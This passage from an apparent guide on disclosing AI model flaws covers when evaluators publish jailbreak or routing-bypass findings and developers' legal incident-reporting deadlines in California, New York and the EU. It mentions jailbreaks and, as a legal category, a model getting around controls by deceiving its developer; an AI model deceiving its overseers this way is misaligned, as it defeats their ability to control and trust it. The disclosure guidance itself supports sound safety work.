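The dates let readers compare how quickly developers respond. They also show that users could still access the faulty version for at least a week after the evaluator found the problem. If the developer had not fixed the flaw, the evaluator would leave out any detail that made it easier to exploit, even if the account became less informative.

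An evaluator who publishes a routing bypass should state when each route was unsafe and whether customers need to change their settings. For a benchmark flaw, the evaluator should list the affected releases and the scores that require new runs. The evaluator should also date each publication and correct it if the repair later fails.

### Legal deadlines for the developer

A notice may also trigger a legal reporting deadline for the company that receives it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

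A bypass that has harmed nobody will rarely meet California's definition. The law covers harm from a materialised catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights. It also covers cases where a model gets around controls by deceiving its developer and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. These cases require no injury, but an ordinary jailbreak or drop in refusals doesn't involve such deception.

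New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 defined safety incidents to include critical failures of technical controls that showed an increased risk of critical harm, so it might have covered a severe bypass. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, and a harmless bypass probably falls outside it. A developer's lawyers would need to check the final definition.

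In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A bypass that causes no harm normally doesn't count as a serious incident, but a signatory may still have to update its risk assessment if the bypass undermines its reasons for considering the model safe enough.

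These laws require reports to authorities, so they don't determine when an evaluator may publish. An embargo also doesn't excuse a developer from a legal duty to report. If the evaluator has seen evidence of harm, she should put it near the top of her notice, with the date, so that the developer's lawyers see it quickly. California must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, and she could use it if the developer didn't respond.

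Developers may tell governments about a bypass even when no law requires it. After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic promised to notify the appropriate US officials of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards with them for testing. An evaluator who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic should expect officials to learn of it before the public does.
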